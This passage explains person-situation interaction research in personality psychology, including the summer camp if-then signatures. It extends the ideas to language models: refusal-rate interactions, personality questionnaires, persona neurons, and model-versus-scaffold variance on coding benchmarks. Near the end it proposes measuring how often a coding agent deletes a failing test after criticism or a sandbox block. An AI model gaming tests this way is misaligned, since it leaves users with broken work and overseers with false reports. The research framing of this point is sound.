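Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt tried to measure those effects directly. In their questionnaires, each person imagined the same situations, such as starting a long car trip, getting up to speak before a large group and receiving a summons from the police, and rated the same reactions to each. The reactions in questionnaires of this type include sweating, a faster heartbeat and enjoyment. This crossed design let them separate the two main effects from the interaction, which here means that some people are unusually anxious in particular situations.

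*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) summarizes results from 22 samples. Differences between people accounted for 8 percent of the variance, differences between situations for 7 percent, and the interaction between the two for 17 percent. In a 1973 critique of situationism, Kenneth Bowers pooled studies with this kind of design and found that, on average, the interaction was larger than the effect of either the person or the situation alone. He took this as support for interactionism, the view that behavior depends on how a particular person responds to a particular situation.

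Bowers also argued that the design of experiments favors situationism. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that personal differences cancel out, and they consider a manipulation successful if it changes behavior. If behavior stays the same, they usually blame the manipulation instead of concluding that people have stable dispositions. He added that observing a link between a situation and a response does not explain the response. For example, an apple falls when someone lets go of it, but explaining why it falls requires gravity.

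Later research found large interactions for other kinds of behavior too, but the shares vary greatly. The table gives approximate percentages of variance from a selection of the studies that Lakey reviews. In all rows except the first and third, the "situation" is another person.

| What the researchers measured | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in imagined situations | 8 | 7 | 17 |
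| Anxiety toward members of a therapy group | 15 | 3 | 37 |
| Five broad personality traits, by self-report | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| How supportive someone finds another person | 27 | 7 | 62 |
| How much leadership a follower sees in a leader | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Performance in a team video game, measured objectively | 63 | 0 | 35 |
| Performance in the same game, rated by the players | 23 | 0 | 74 |

The last two rows describe the same games. The objective scores depended mostly on each player's own skill, while the players' ratings depended mostly on whom they played with. The claim that interactions matter more than persons would therefore be true only of the ratings.

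The person's share of the variance can also change with the topic of conversation. In 1983, Lynn Miller and colleagues studied how much people revealed about themselves to different partners. Krahé reports that a person's general openness accounted for 39 percent of the variance on less intimate topics but only 14 percent on intimate ones. Nearly all the rest came from the particular pair of people, though this part also included random error. Only 1 percent came from a general ability to draw others out.

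### Why the percentages mislead

Stephen Golding argued in 1975 that these percentages of variance were the wrong evidence for deciding among the rival theories, and recommended the coefficients of generalizability theory instead. Endler and Hunt's questionnaire illustrates the problem. According to *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975), it had a reliability of 0.95, yet only 5 percent of its variance came from differences between people. The trait therefore looks negligible when judged by its share of the variance, even though the reliability suggests that the questionnaire measures it very well.

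These figures are compatible because reliability concerns a person's average over all the questions, while the 5 percent concerns single answers. For example, suppose a questionnaire has 120 questions, and of every 100 units of variance in single answers, 5 come from people's general anxiety, 65 from differences between questions that affect everybody alike, and 30 from everything else. The 65 units cannot change anyone's rank, because everyone answers the same questions. If the 30 units are independent from one question to the next, averaging divides them by 120, leaving 0.25. The reliability is then 5/5.25, or 0.95. Without averaging, leaving out the 65 units would raise the trait's share of the variance in single answers from 5 to 14 percent.

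The 1975 article argues that researchers should leave out the variance from situations and reactions when they judge how large the differences between people are. This is right for ranking people by general anxiety, but it would be wrong for a researcher who wants to know how much a summons frightens people, because the variance from situations is part of what they need to measure.

The percentages also depend on which people and situations a researcher samples. Adrian Furnham and Jos Jaspars argued in 1983 that investigators may therefore have confirmed their own theories through the people and situations they chose. *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness to measure sources* (Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi, 1981) raised the same concern about Endler and Hunt's nonrandom choice of situations and reactions. It also objected that a large interaction does not show which characteristics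 of the person combine with which characteristics of the situation.

Endler and Hunt's questionnaires are also limited as evidence about conduct because they recorded how people said they would react to imagined situations. People may be wrong about themselves, and someone who says that speeches make him sweat may give them calmly.

### Strong and weak situations

Mischel thought that personality mattered more in some situations than in others. In 1973 he described what later psychologists called situational strength. A situation is strong if people interpret it in the same way, expect the same response to be appropriate, and have enough incentive and skill to give that response. Most people then act alike, whatever their personalities. In a weak situation, people are unsure what to do, so their personalities affect their behavior more.

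Traffic lights are a common example. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, whether they are cautious or daring. At a yellow light, cautious drivers tend to stop and daring ones tend to speed through. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of each type. If 80 percent of cautious drivers and 30 percent of daring ones stop at yellow, the correlation between caution and stopping is 0.50. If 98 and 96 percent stop at red, the correlation is 0.06, although the drivers' personalities are the same.

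A strong situation can explain little of the variance in a study. If a researcher observes people only at red lights, the situation explains none of the variance in their behavior, even though the red light is why almost everyone stops. Researchers studying traits can therefore miss a situation's effect if they hold it constant. Real differences between people can also go unnoticed when researchers observe them only in strong situations.

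Psychologists have studied situational strength outside traffic. In a 1974 study by Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard, participants judged very few behaviors appropriate in a church service or a job interview, but many appropriate in one's own room. At work, situational strength can come from clear instructions, consistent signals, limits on what employees can do, and serious consequences. In 2009, Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio combined results from many studies and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations with weak situations than in those with strong ones.

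The idea is plausible enough that psychologists have sometimes assumed it without testing it, as William Cooper and Michael Withey argued in 2009. Some tests have not supported it. In a 2017 study by Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler, the strength of the cues did not change how strongly narcissism was related to self-promotion.

Demanding situations are not always strong ones, because people may lack the skills to meet the demands. Krahé describes a 1987 study in which Jack Wright and Mischel observed emotionally disturbed boys. The boys' aggression and withdrawal were more consistent in situations that required a lot of thought and self-control than in easier ones. Mischel regarded such consistency as a sign of trouble adapting, because he thought flexible people adjust their behavior to the circumstances.

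### Varying around a stable average

In 2001, William Fleeson studied the same variability differently, by having participants repeatedly report how they were behaving during their daily lives. The same person's behavior varied widely and could go from talkative to withdrawn within a few hours. But the average of each person's reports over many occasions was very stable.

He therefore proposed describing a trait as a distribution of momentary behavior instead of a single level. An extraverted person's distribution lies toward the talkative and energetic end, though it may include many quiet moments. Two people with the same average can differ in how widely they vary around it, or in which direction their unusual moments tend to lie.

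Suppose that Anna averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale of talkativeness and Ben averages 3.5, and that each varies around their average with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, Anna will be more talkative than Ben at about 72 percent of randomly chosen moments. Someone who saw them together only once would therefore have about a 28 percent chance of seeing Ben talk more. If each person's talkativeness were averaged over 25 moments, Anna's average would be higher more than 99 percent of the time.

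A later analysis by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined studies with more than 800 participants and found the same pattern of wide variation and stable averages. Personality predicts how people behave on average over the long run much better than it predicts what they do at a single moment, which helps explain why Mischel and his critics reached such different conclusions. However, the finding concerns situations from people's own lives, which they partly choose. An extravert who goes to many parties may be talkative on average partly because of the parties.

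Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed this description into whole trait theory in 2015. In this theory, a trait includes both the distribution and the processes that produce it, such as a person's goals, beliefs and interpretations of events. Someone who wants to make friends may become more talkative at a gathering, while someone who expects rejection may become quieter. These processes could explain both the variation and the stable average, but they are much harder to measure than behavior. Some critics doubt that researchers can measure them well enough to test the theory seriously.

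### Where the dispute stands

Few psychologists now defend either extreme position. Funder says the argument over whether traits exist ended long ago, and points to research in which personality measures predict both behavior in the laboratory and important outcomes in people's lives. Personality ratings also remain fairly stable for decades. Krahé cites correlations of about 0.70 and above over periods of up to thirty years. One study used behavior instead of ratings. It measured people's susceptibility to hypnosis by testing, for example, whether their arms stiffened when a hypnotist suggested it, and found a correlation of 0.71 across twenty-five years.

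Psychologists also widely accept that people's behavior changes a great deal with the situation. Kurt Lewin expressed this common ground long before Mischel's book with the formula B = f(P, S), where behavior is a function of the person and the situation. Funder thinks researchers misuse the formula when they apply analysis of variance to find out which of the two is more powerful, because one can matter more without the other mattering less.

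Psychologists still disagree about how well people judge character. Many textbooks teach that people make a "fundamental attribution error" by exaggerating the role of personality and overlooking the situation. Funder doubts that people always err in this direction. He argues that if they consistently underestimated situations, they would often be surprised by how easily small changes in circumstances alter what others do. More often, parents, governments and experimenters are disappointed by how little their efforts change behavior. His argument rests on common experience and doesn't show how often people misjudge particular situations.

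Interactions are the other unsettled matter. Lakey finds large interactions in almost everything that researchers have examined with suitable designs, but Funder notes that psychologists have had trouble finding specific interactions that reappear in new studies. Both can be true, because researchers can measure the total amount of interaction without knowing what produces it. A study can establish that people differ in which situations make them anxious without explaining why one person fears speeches and another fears a police summons. Researchers also lack a generally accepted way to classify situations, which makes it hard to predict how someone will behave in a new one. Lakey complains that investigators have often measured a large interaction and stopped there. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Wright went further, observing children at a summer camp to find out whether each child's pattern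 of reacting to different situations would recur.

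## Can a pattern of varying with the situation itself be stable?

The camp was a residential treatment program for children with behavior problems, mainly aggression and poor self-control. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that observers followed children aged 7 to 13 there for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours each. Bowers had already found large interactions between person and situation, but a large interaction in one set of data can be partly chance, so it doesn't show that the same child will react the same way next time. If a pattern such as "aggressive when warned, friendly when praised" does recur, psychologists call it an if-then signature.

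### Five situations at a summer camp

Earlier studies of consistency had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as a dining hall or an arithmetic test. But a child in a dining hall may be teased, praised or warned. To find out which distinctions mattered at the camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or another child.

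The researchers then chose five situations, three unpleasant and two pleasant. In the unpleasant ones, another child teased, provoked or threatened the child, or an adult warned the child or imposed a "time out" from the group's activity. In the pleasant ones, another child approached the child in a friendly way or an adult praised the child. Observers recorded how often each child responded with verbal aggression, physical aggression, compliance, whining or friendly talk.

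Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the raw frequencies would have given nearly everyone a similar profile. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright, who reported the results in 1994, removed this shared pattern by subtracting the camp's average for each situation from a child's score and dividing by the standard deviation for that situation. Suppose children respond to 20 percent of warnings with verbal aggression on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A child who does so 40 percent of the time scores +2. If the same child responds aggressively to 50 percent of teasing, which is also the camp average, the score for teasing is 0. The child is more aggressive when teased than when warned, but is more aggressive than average only when warned.

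They calculated the scores separately for two non-overlapping sets of occasions, which gave every child two profiles. The correlation between the two is the child's profile stability. A correlation compares the ups and downs of the profiles and ignores their average height, so being equally aggressive everywhere, by the camp's standards, does not raise a child's profile stability. If the ups and downs were due only to chance, profile stability should average about zero.

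| Behavior | Average stability over all five situations | Average stability over the three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

All four averages over five situations were too large to be due to chance. Physical aggression has no such average because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after being praised. Using only the unpleasant situations is a harder test, because a child's pattern can't appear stable merely because the child reacts unusually to unpleasantness in general. On this test, the figures for verbal aggression and compliance were clearly too large to be due to chance, and so was the figure for physical aggression, though by less. The figures for whining and friendly talk could have arisen by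 chance.

Individual profiles could differ greatly. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the camp average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, after a friendly approach, and not especially aggressive after a warning. Profile stability was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. A correlation of 0.49 over five points is weak evidence about any one child, so the case for signatures depends on the averages.

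*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the children were still inconsistent in the older sense, because aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict aggression in another. A stable signature can even cause this inconsistency, since children whose profiles have different shapes change places in the ranking when the situation changes. Mischel imagines two people with the same average level of aggression, although one is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse.

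Signatures may also explain why some people consider themselves consistent when observers don't. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students in settings such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who called themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across these settings than the others. But their profile stability was close to 0.5, while the other students' was negligible. Perhaps they had noticed that they behaved the same way in the same setting.

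### From reading a situation to acting on it

Mischel and Shoda explain this pattern by proposing that people respond to what a situation means to them. Their theory, the cognitive-affective personality system, describes a network of five kinds of mental units: ways of categorizing people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting. Features of a situation activate some of these units, which then activate or suppress others until the person acts. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected. A person's connections stay much the same across situations, but different situations activate different parts of the network.

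For example, someone waiting for medical test results may notice signs of danger and become anxious, which makes them look for more signs. If they also believe that nothing can be done, the anxiety grows, and the belief and the anxiety together trigger defensive plans. The person's behavior depends both on the wait and on the links among these thoughts and feelings.

Two people who are equally irritable on average can have opposite patterns of irritability. One becomes irritated when she thinks others are ignoring her. The other is happiest alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. She will be more irritable than he is in a place where people rarely start conversations, and less irritable where they often do.

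Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 individuals on a computer who differed only in their networks, and exposed each to 15 situations. The average profile stability was 0.66, and 90 individuals had a stability above 0.20. Some individuals also showed more of the behavior than others on average, although the simulation contained no unit for a general trait. So a difference in average level doesn't require a corresponding part of the mind. The 0.66 means little in itself because, as Mischel and Shoda acknowledge, it depends on how much unpredictability they put into the simulation. The simulation shows that a network of this kind could produce signatures, but it doesn't show that people's minds contain such a network.

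The theory is also easy to use circularly. If a psychologist infers how an adolescent interprets a situation from what the adolescent then does, some network will fit almost any stable pattern. A proper test has to measure the interpretation separately. For instance, a researcher could first find out whether each adolescent tends to see spilled milk in a cafeteria line as an accident or as teasing, then predict who will react angrily.

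### Replications and doubts

In 2004 Mischel thought the camp study was perhaps the strongest evidence for stable signatures, though he cited several other studies with similar results. The children were at the camp because of their behavior, so they may not represent people in general. *Behavioral consistency in the digital age* repeated the 1994 analysis with smartphone records from 780 people, covering 28,692 days. It treated each of 21 apps as a situation and measured how much a person used it on a given day. It then standardized the scores for each app and correlated the profiles of different days.

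For the number of times people opened each app, the average correlation was 0.73 between two days from the same person and 0.30 between days from two different people. For the time spent in each app, the figures were 0.81 and 0.49. More than a third of the time, a statistical model trained on six days of data could identify which of the 780 people the seventh day's data came from.

Standardizing had not reduced the similarity between different people to zero. One likely reason is that many people don't open a given app on a given day, and all of them receive the same score for it. Strangers' profiles had a correlation of 0.49 for time spent, slightly higher than the correlation between a camp child's own profiles for verbal aggression. The camp result wasn't necessarily an accident, because behavior there may have been distributed very differently. But Shoda, Mischel and Wright tested their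 averages against zero, and the correlation between different children's profiles would have been a safer baseline.

The smartphone study is less convincing as evidence about reactions to situations. Opening an app means choosing a situation, and someone who has never installed Twitter will show a stable pattern of not opening it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine what people did inside the apps.

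Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, came closer to the original idea. Across five studies, 952 people contributed 32,052 reports from their daily lives. For each person, the researchers estimated how strongly features of the situation, such as whether it called for work or thought, went together with the person's state at that moment. These links differed substantially between people, but their average reliability was only 0.47 and their average stability over a short period was 0.43. They were weakly and inconsistently related to people's traits and happiness. The links may capture something traits miss, or the estimates may be too imprecise to correlate with much else.

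Kuper's later DFG project description, *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, criticizes earlier research of this kind for relying almost entirely on one method at a time, often self-reports. If the same person rates both the situation and their own state, a bad mood can make both ratings more negative and create a link that an outside observer wouldn't see. The camp study avoided this problem by using trained observers, but few researchers can observe each participant for 167 hours.

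Some psychologists also use "signature" more loosely. Zuroff (2021), in *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion*, applies it to any interaction between person and situation, and estimates these interactions from questionnaires about eight domains of the self. The stricter definition counts only interactions that recur.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose that two language models receive questions about medication doses and questions about computer security, and refuse to answer some of them.

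| | Medication questions refused | Security questions refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both models have the same average refusal rate, as do both kinds of question, so neither factor has a main effect. Each of the four rates differs from 20 percent by 10 points, entirely because of the interaction. Reporting only the overall rates would make the models look interchangeable, but model A would refuse a nurse's questions about doses three times as often as the other model.

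Suppose the percentages come from only ten runs in each cell, so that model A refused three medication questions and one security question, while model B refused one medication question and three security questions. This could easily be luck. If both models had a true refusal rate of 20 percent for both kinds of question, an interaction at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about one in six such experiments.

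The remedy is to run the experiment again. If model A now refuses four medication questions and one security question, while model B refuses no medication questions and two security questions, the pattern has recurred. If A refuses one medication question and two security questions, while B refuses three medication questions and two security questions, the pattern has reversed, and the first result was probably chance. One repetition isn't conclusive, because chance alone would reproduce the direction of the pattern nearly half the time.

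A real signature may also recur only roughly if there are few runs. The interaction variance in the table is 10², or 100. With ten runs per cell, the noise in refusal rates like these has a variance of about 150. In a large study with these variances, the interaction effects from two separate sets of runs would have an expected correlation of 100/(100 + 150), or 0.40. With 100 runs per cell, the noise variance drops to 15 and the expected correlation rises to 0.87. A figure like the camp's 0.47 for verbal aggression could therefore reflect strong signatures observed on few occasions or weaker ones observed on many.

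Two situations are too few for a profile correlation. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the correlation between a model's two profiles would be exactly +1 or −1 unless one profile was flat. Three are not much better, which is a reason to be careful with individual results from the camp's three unpleasant situations.

The new runs also need new questions, because a model that always selects the most probable next word will give practically the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. Its profile would recur perfectly even if every refusal depended on an accident of wording. The camp researchers compared new occasions of teasing with earlier ones, and the equivalent here is a new set of medication questions. A signature that belongs to the model should also recur in more than one scaffold, since the same scaffold can make one model more cautious and another less so.

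### Questionnaires and borrowed personas

Most research that looks for a similar pattern in language models uses personality questionnaires. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), both under neutral conditions and after telling the model to imagine one of 12 contexts. Six were places, such as a bar, a campus or a vehicle, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. They tested four models on their own and also ran one of them, GPT-4o-mini, in two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. In some trials, they also assigned the model a personality beforehand. In total, they collected 39,240 trait records.

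The models shifted by different amounts and in different directions. On a scale with a maximum of 60, some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion scores rose by as much as 10 points in settings such as a vehicle or a campus. Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose most clearly in social settings, by more than 7 points in the bar. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b typically lost about 2 points in conscientiousness and gained up to 5 in neuroticism in homes and service settings. Divorce and unemployment produced the largest shifts overall.

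These results have the form of if-then profiles, but PTCBENCH doesn't establish that they are signatures. Yu and colleagues repeated the neutral measurement five times and found very little variation, so the starting point was stable. To show that the shifts were stable too, they would have needed to compare each model's profile of shifts between separate sets of runs, preferably with new descriptions of each place and event.

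The shifts may not persist when the wording changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave questionnaires repeatedly to people and to models. The models' scores varied more between administrations than people's did, and rewording the items changed the models' answers more. The researchers concluded that a model's personality depends largely on its input. Yu and colleagues' steady baselines show that some procedures produce less instability than others, but a difference between "bar" and "campus" could still come from the particular sentences that describe them.

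A model that reports more neuroticism after reading that it has lost its job may only be predicting how an unemployed person would answer. We cannot tell from the questionnaire whether the model would then make more careless edits to a program.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tried to connect questionnaire-like traits with a model's internal activity and its behavior in social tasks. They borrowed Funder's idea that person, situation and behavior have to be understood together. In their study, the "person" is a feature inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fairly small model. They looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

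For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They then searched for features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After the texts were paraphrased, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words. The features for neuroticism and openness were less robust to paraphrasing. The difference between the number of high and low reactions in which the feature was active fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness.

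Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model answered questions from TRAIT, a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and asks for advice. The model explained its reasoning and chose among options that express different levels of a trait. They report that its choices shifted in the expected direction across varied situations and that its answers remained coherent. The same changes improved some abilities and worsened others on SocialEval, a benchmark of social intelligence.

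This is good evidence that an internal feature can influence a general tendency, but it is little evidence about signatures. The trait score is the share of high-trait choices across all situations, so it averages out the variation that makes up a signature. The experiment also changes the model from the inside instead of measuring how the unaltered model varies. And because it uses only one model, there is no group average to subtract, whereas there was one at the camp.

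In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined differences between situations. They instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to each answer questions on 30 topics with opposite personalities, such as an extravert and an introvert. They called a neuron, one of the network's small units, a "persona neuron" for a topic if how often it was active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two personalities.

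Different topics involved different neurons. The largest differences between topics within one trait were comparable to those between traits, and similar topics had similar patterns. When Wei and colleagues examined 1,200 questions on each of four topics, the internal activity for each topic formed a distinct cluster, although some overlapped. They take this as evidence of stable patterns linking situation and behavior.

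The clusters don't fully support that conclusion. The measurements include how active the neurons were overall, so some of the clustering may reflect the subject under discussion. The researchers also produced the clusters with a method that searches for the best way to separate groups they had already labeled, so the result needs checking on new questions. A steering test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives some indirect support. When the researchers strengthened the neurons from topics similar to the current question, the model's average score for expressing the requested personality was 9.59 out of 10, against 9.43 for an earlier neuron-based method. But because the personality was requested, a stable pattern would show how the model plays a part in different situations, not how it behaves when it hasn't been given one.

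Questionnaire answers and prompted personas can also differ from a model's behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 research by Han and others in which persona instructions changed how models described themselves but were only weakly connected with how they behaved. A profile of how an agent acts would have to come from its trajectories. Researchers could record, for example, how often a coding agent deletes a failing test after a user has criticized its work, after the sandbox has blocked a command and after an earlier repair has succeeded. They would need to test several models on several versions of each situation, in two separate sets of runs, and check whether a model's two profiles resemble each other more than they resemble other models' profiles.

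None of this research on language models has run that test. PTCBENCH also suggests that a model might not keep the same profile when its scaffold changes. In some of the imagined places, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell by about 2 points when it ran on its own and by about 4 to 6 in CAMEL. In AutoGen, it fell by nearly 20 points in several of them.

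## How much of an agent's success at tasks belongs to the model?

Scoring whether an agent completes its task is far easier than establishing an if-then signature, and in 2026 several groups estimated how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to such scores. Two of them got nearly opposite results on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In May, Zhang and colleagues found almost eight times as much variance from changing the scaffold as from changing the model. In November, Bulut attributed 81 percent of the variance in agents' ability to the model and 14 percent to the scaffold. Both results follow from the data, but the studies compared very different sets of models.

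### What coding leaderboards show

Bulut's data came from 166 submissions to the public leaderboard between October 2023 and September 2026, each with results for all 500 tasks. The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test taker is and how difficult each question is. Here the test takers are agents:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

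The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 when the two are equally likely. The table gives each part's percentage share of the variance in ability. It includes a second leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a computer terminal, each to be attempted five times.

| Submissions | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
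| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with one disclosed model | 68 | 24 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 in which models and scaffolds cross | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 in which models and scaffolds cross | 91 | 5 | 4 |

Bulut distrusts the first row because most models there appear in only one scaffold, which confounds the effects of model and scaffold. The model's share rises from 53 percent in that row to 81 percent in the crossed subset partly because the models in the subset also differ more from one another. The estimated model variance rises from 1.66 to 5.11, while the scaffold variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the model's share in the crossed subset would have been 59 percent.

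The estimates for the crossed subset are also imprecise: the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The Terminal-Bench estimates are more precise, with plausible ranges of 82 to 93 percent for the model and 4 to 14 percent for the scaffold. The Terminal-Bench team also ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. As a check, Bulut estimated the model effects without any Terminus 2 results and compared them with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both estimates.

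A scaffold can make a practical difference even if its share is small. Suppose an agent with an average scaffold completes a task half the time. On Terminal-Bench, where the scaffold's share is 8 percent, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the agent's success rate to 62 percent, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to 82 percent. In the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified, the same improvements would raise it to 72 and 91 percent.

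Bulut also hid submissions from the analysis and predicted their results. For 36 SWE-bench submissions whose model and scaffold both appeared in other submissions, but not together, the predicted success rate was off by 7.4 points on average. Predictions that used only the average of the same model's other submissions were off by 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold did not help. On Terminal-Bench, information about the scaffold reduced the error from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

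### The scaffold as the binding constraint

Zhang and colleagues claim that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks and among comparable frontier models. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

Their theoretical argument comes from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves using feedback. Because the model has no memory between steps except what the scaffold puts in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues argue that long runs depend on three properties of the scaffold:

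- **Stability:** whether the agent can be expected to move toward its goal, or at least not away from it, at each step.
- **Context drift:** how quickly information relevant to the task disappears from the prompt.
- **Control lag:** how many steps pass between the detection of an error and the arrival of a correction in the prompt.

This explains how a bad scaffold can hold back a good model, but not how often it does. Under the paper's definition, stability depends partly on the model, because it depends on how the situation changes after each action and the model chooses the action. The paper's experiment did not measure any of the three quantities.

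The paper also collects examples of large scaffold effects from public leaderboards. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran the same models in SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and in its own general-purpose scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent and 34 percent in the general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 percent, and the difference for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Although the scaffold greatly changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in both scaffolds.

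On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of two of them. This is less convincing evidence, because gains that similar can reverse the order only if the two models started within about 0.1 points of each other.

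Public results like these come from different teams with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three versions of a scaffold, running each combination twice on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal version put the entire history in every prompt, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved version shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried some failures. The full version added a self-check after every step, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

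| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Scaffold's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The models' averages differ from the grand mean by +0.1, +0.9 and −0.9 points, and the average of the squared differences is 0.56. For the scaffolds, the differences are −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1, and the average square is 16.67. The remainders in the nine cells, which combine interaction and noise, have an average square of 1.81. The model therefore accounts for about 3 percent of the variance among the nine scores, the scaffold for 88 percent, and interaction and noise for 9 percent.

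The published ratio of 7.8 counts the interaction in both the scaffold variance (16.67 + 1.81) and the model variance (0.56 + 1.81). Without the interaction, the scaffold's variance is about 30 times the model's.

The run records suggest why the better scaffolds helped. With the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps or damaged something else. The improved scaffold reduced malformed tool calls and overly broad edits. The checks in the full scaffold caught failed edits and repairs that broke other tests.

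### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues selected three models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. The scaffolds in the study ranged from deliberately bare to fully equipped. Submissions to the public leaderboard span three years of model progress, with success rates from 0.4 to 79.2 percent.

Because each factor's share of the variance depends on the sample, this contrast is enough to reverse the result. The three models' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.75 points. With a standard deviation of 12 points and everything else unchanged, the model would have accounted for 89 percent of the variance and the scaffold for 10 percent.

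The result depends less on including the bare scaffold than on the choice of models. Without the bare scaffold, the choice of scaffold still accounts for 71 percent of the variation in the remaining six scores, the model for 4 percent, and interaction and noise for 25 percent. But the experiment doesn't show that better scaffolds would have let the models of 2023 match those of 2026.

"Comparable" models are also hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a leaderboard whose scores depend partly on scaffolds. A gap between two models' scores there, or the lack of one, may not hold when both models run in the same scaffold.

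### Could the ranking reversals be chance?

Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals, in which one model beats another in one scaffold and loses to it in another. Three pairs of models compared across three pairs of scaffolds make nine comparisons, but at most six can be reversals. Any two models must finish in the same order in at least two of the three scaffolds, so each pair of models can reverse at most twice.

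Chance could easily produce all six reversals. If the models were interchangeable and each scaffold ranked them in a random order, without ties, an experiment would show six reversals, the maximum, nearly half the time. For any first ranking, 17 of the 36 possible combinations of the second and third rankings give six reversals.

Three of the six reversals depend on a half-point gap, which is one task in one of the two runs. Those three did not appear in the first run because GLM-5.1 tied with Kimi K2.6 in the minimal scaffold and GPT-5.4 tied with Kimi K2.6 in the improved one. All six appeared in the second run.

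For each of the nine pairs of model and scaffold, the number of tasks completed differed by at most one between the two runs. If even ten of the 100 tasks had a 50% chance of success for each pair, all nine differences would be this small in only about one in 500 experiments. However, two runs of the same 100 tasks don't show whether the rankings would hold for other tasks.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighboring entries among the top thirty on the full leaderboard. Two neighbors typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, or about 12 percent, with one succeeding where the other failed. If two equally good models had different results on 12 of 100 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of √12, or about 3.5 points. By this rough estimate, eight of the nine gaps between models in the table above are smaller than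 one standard error.

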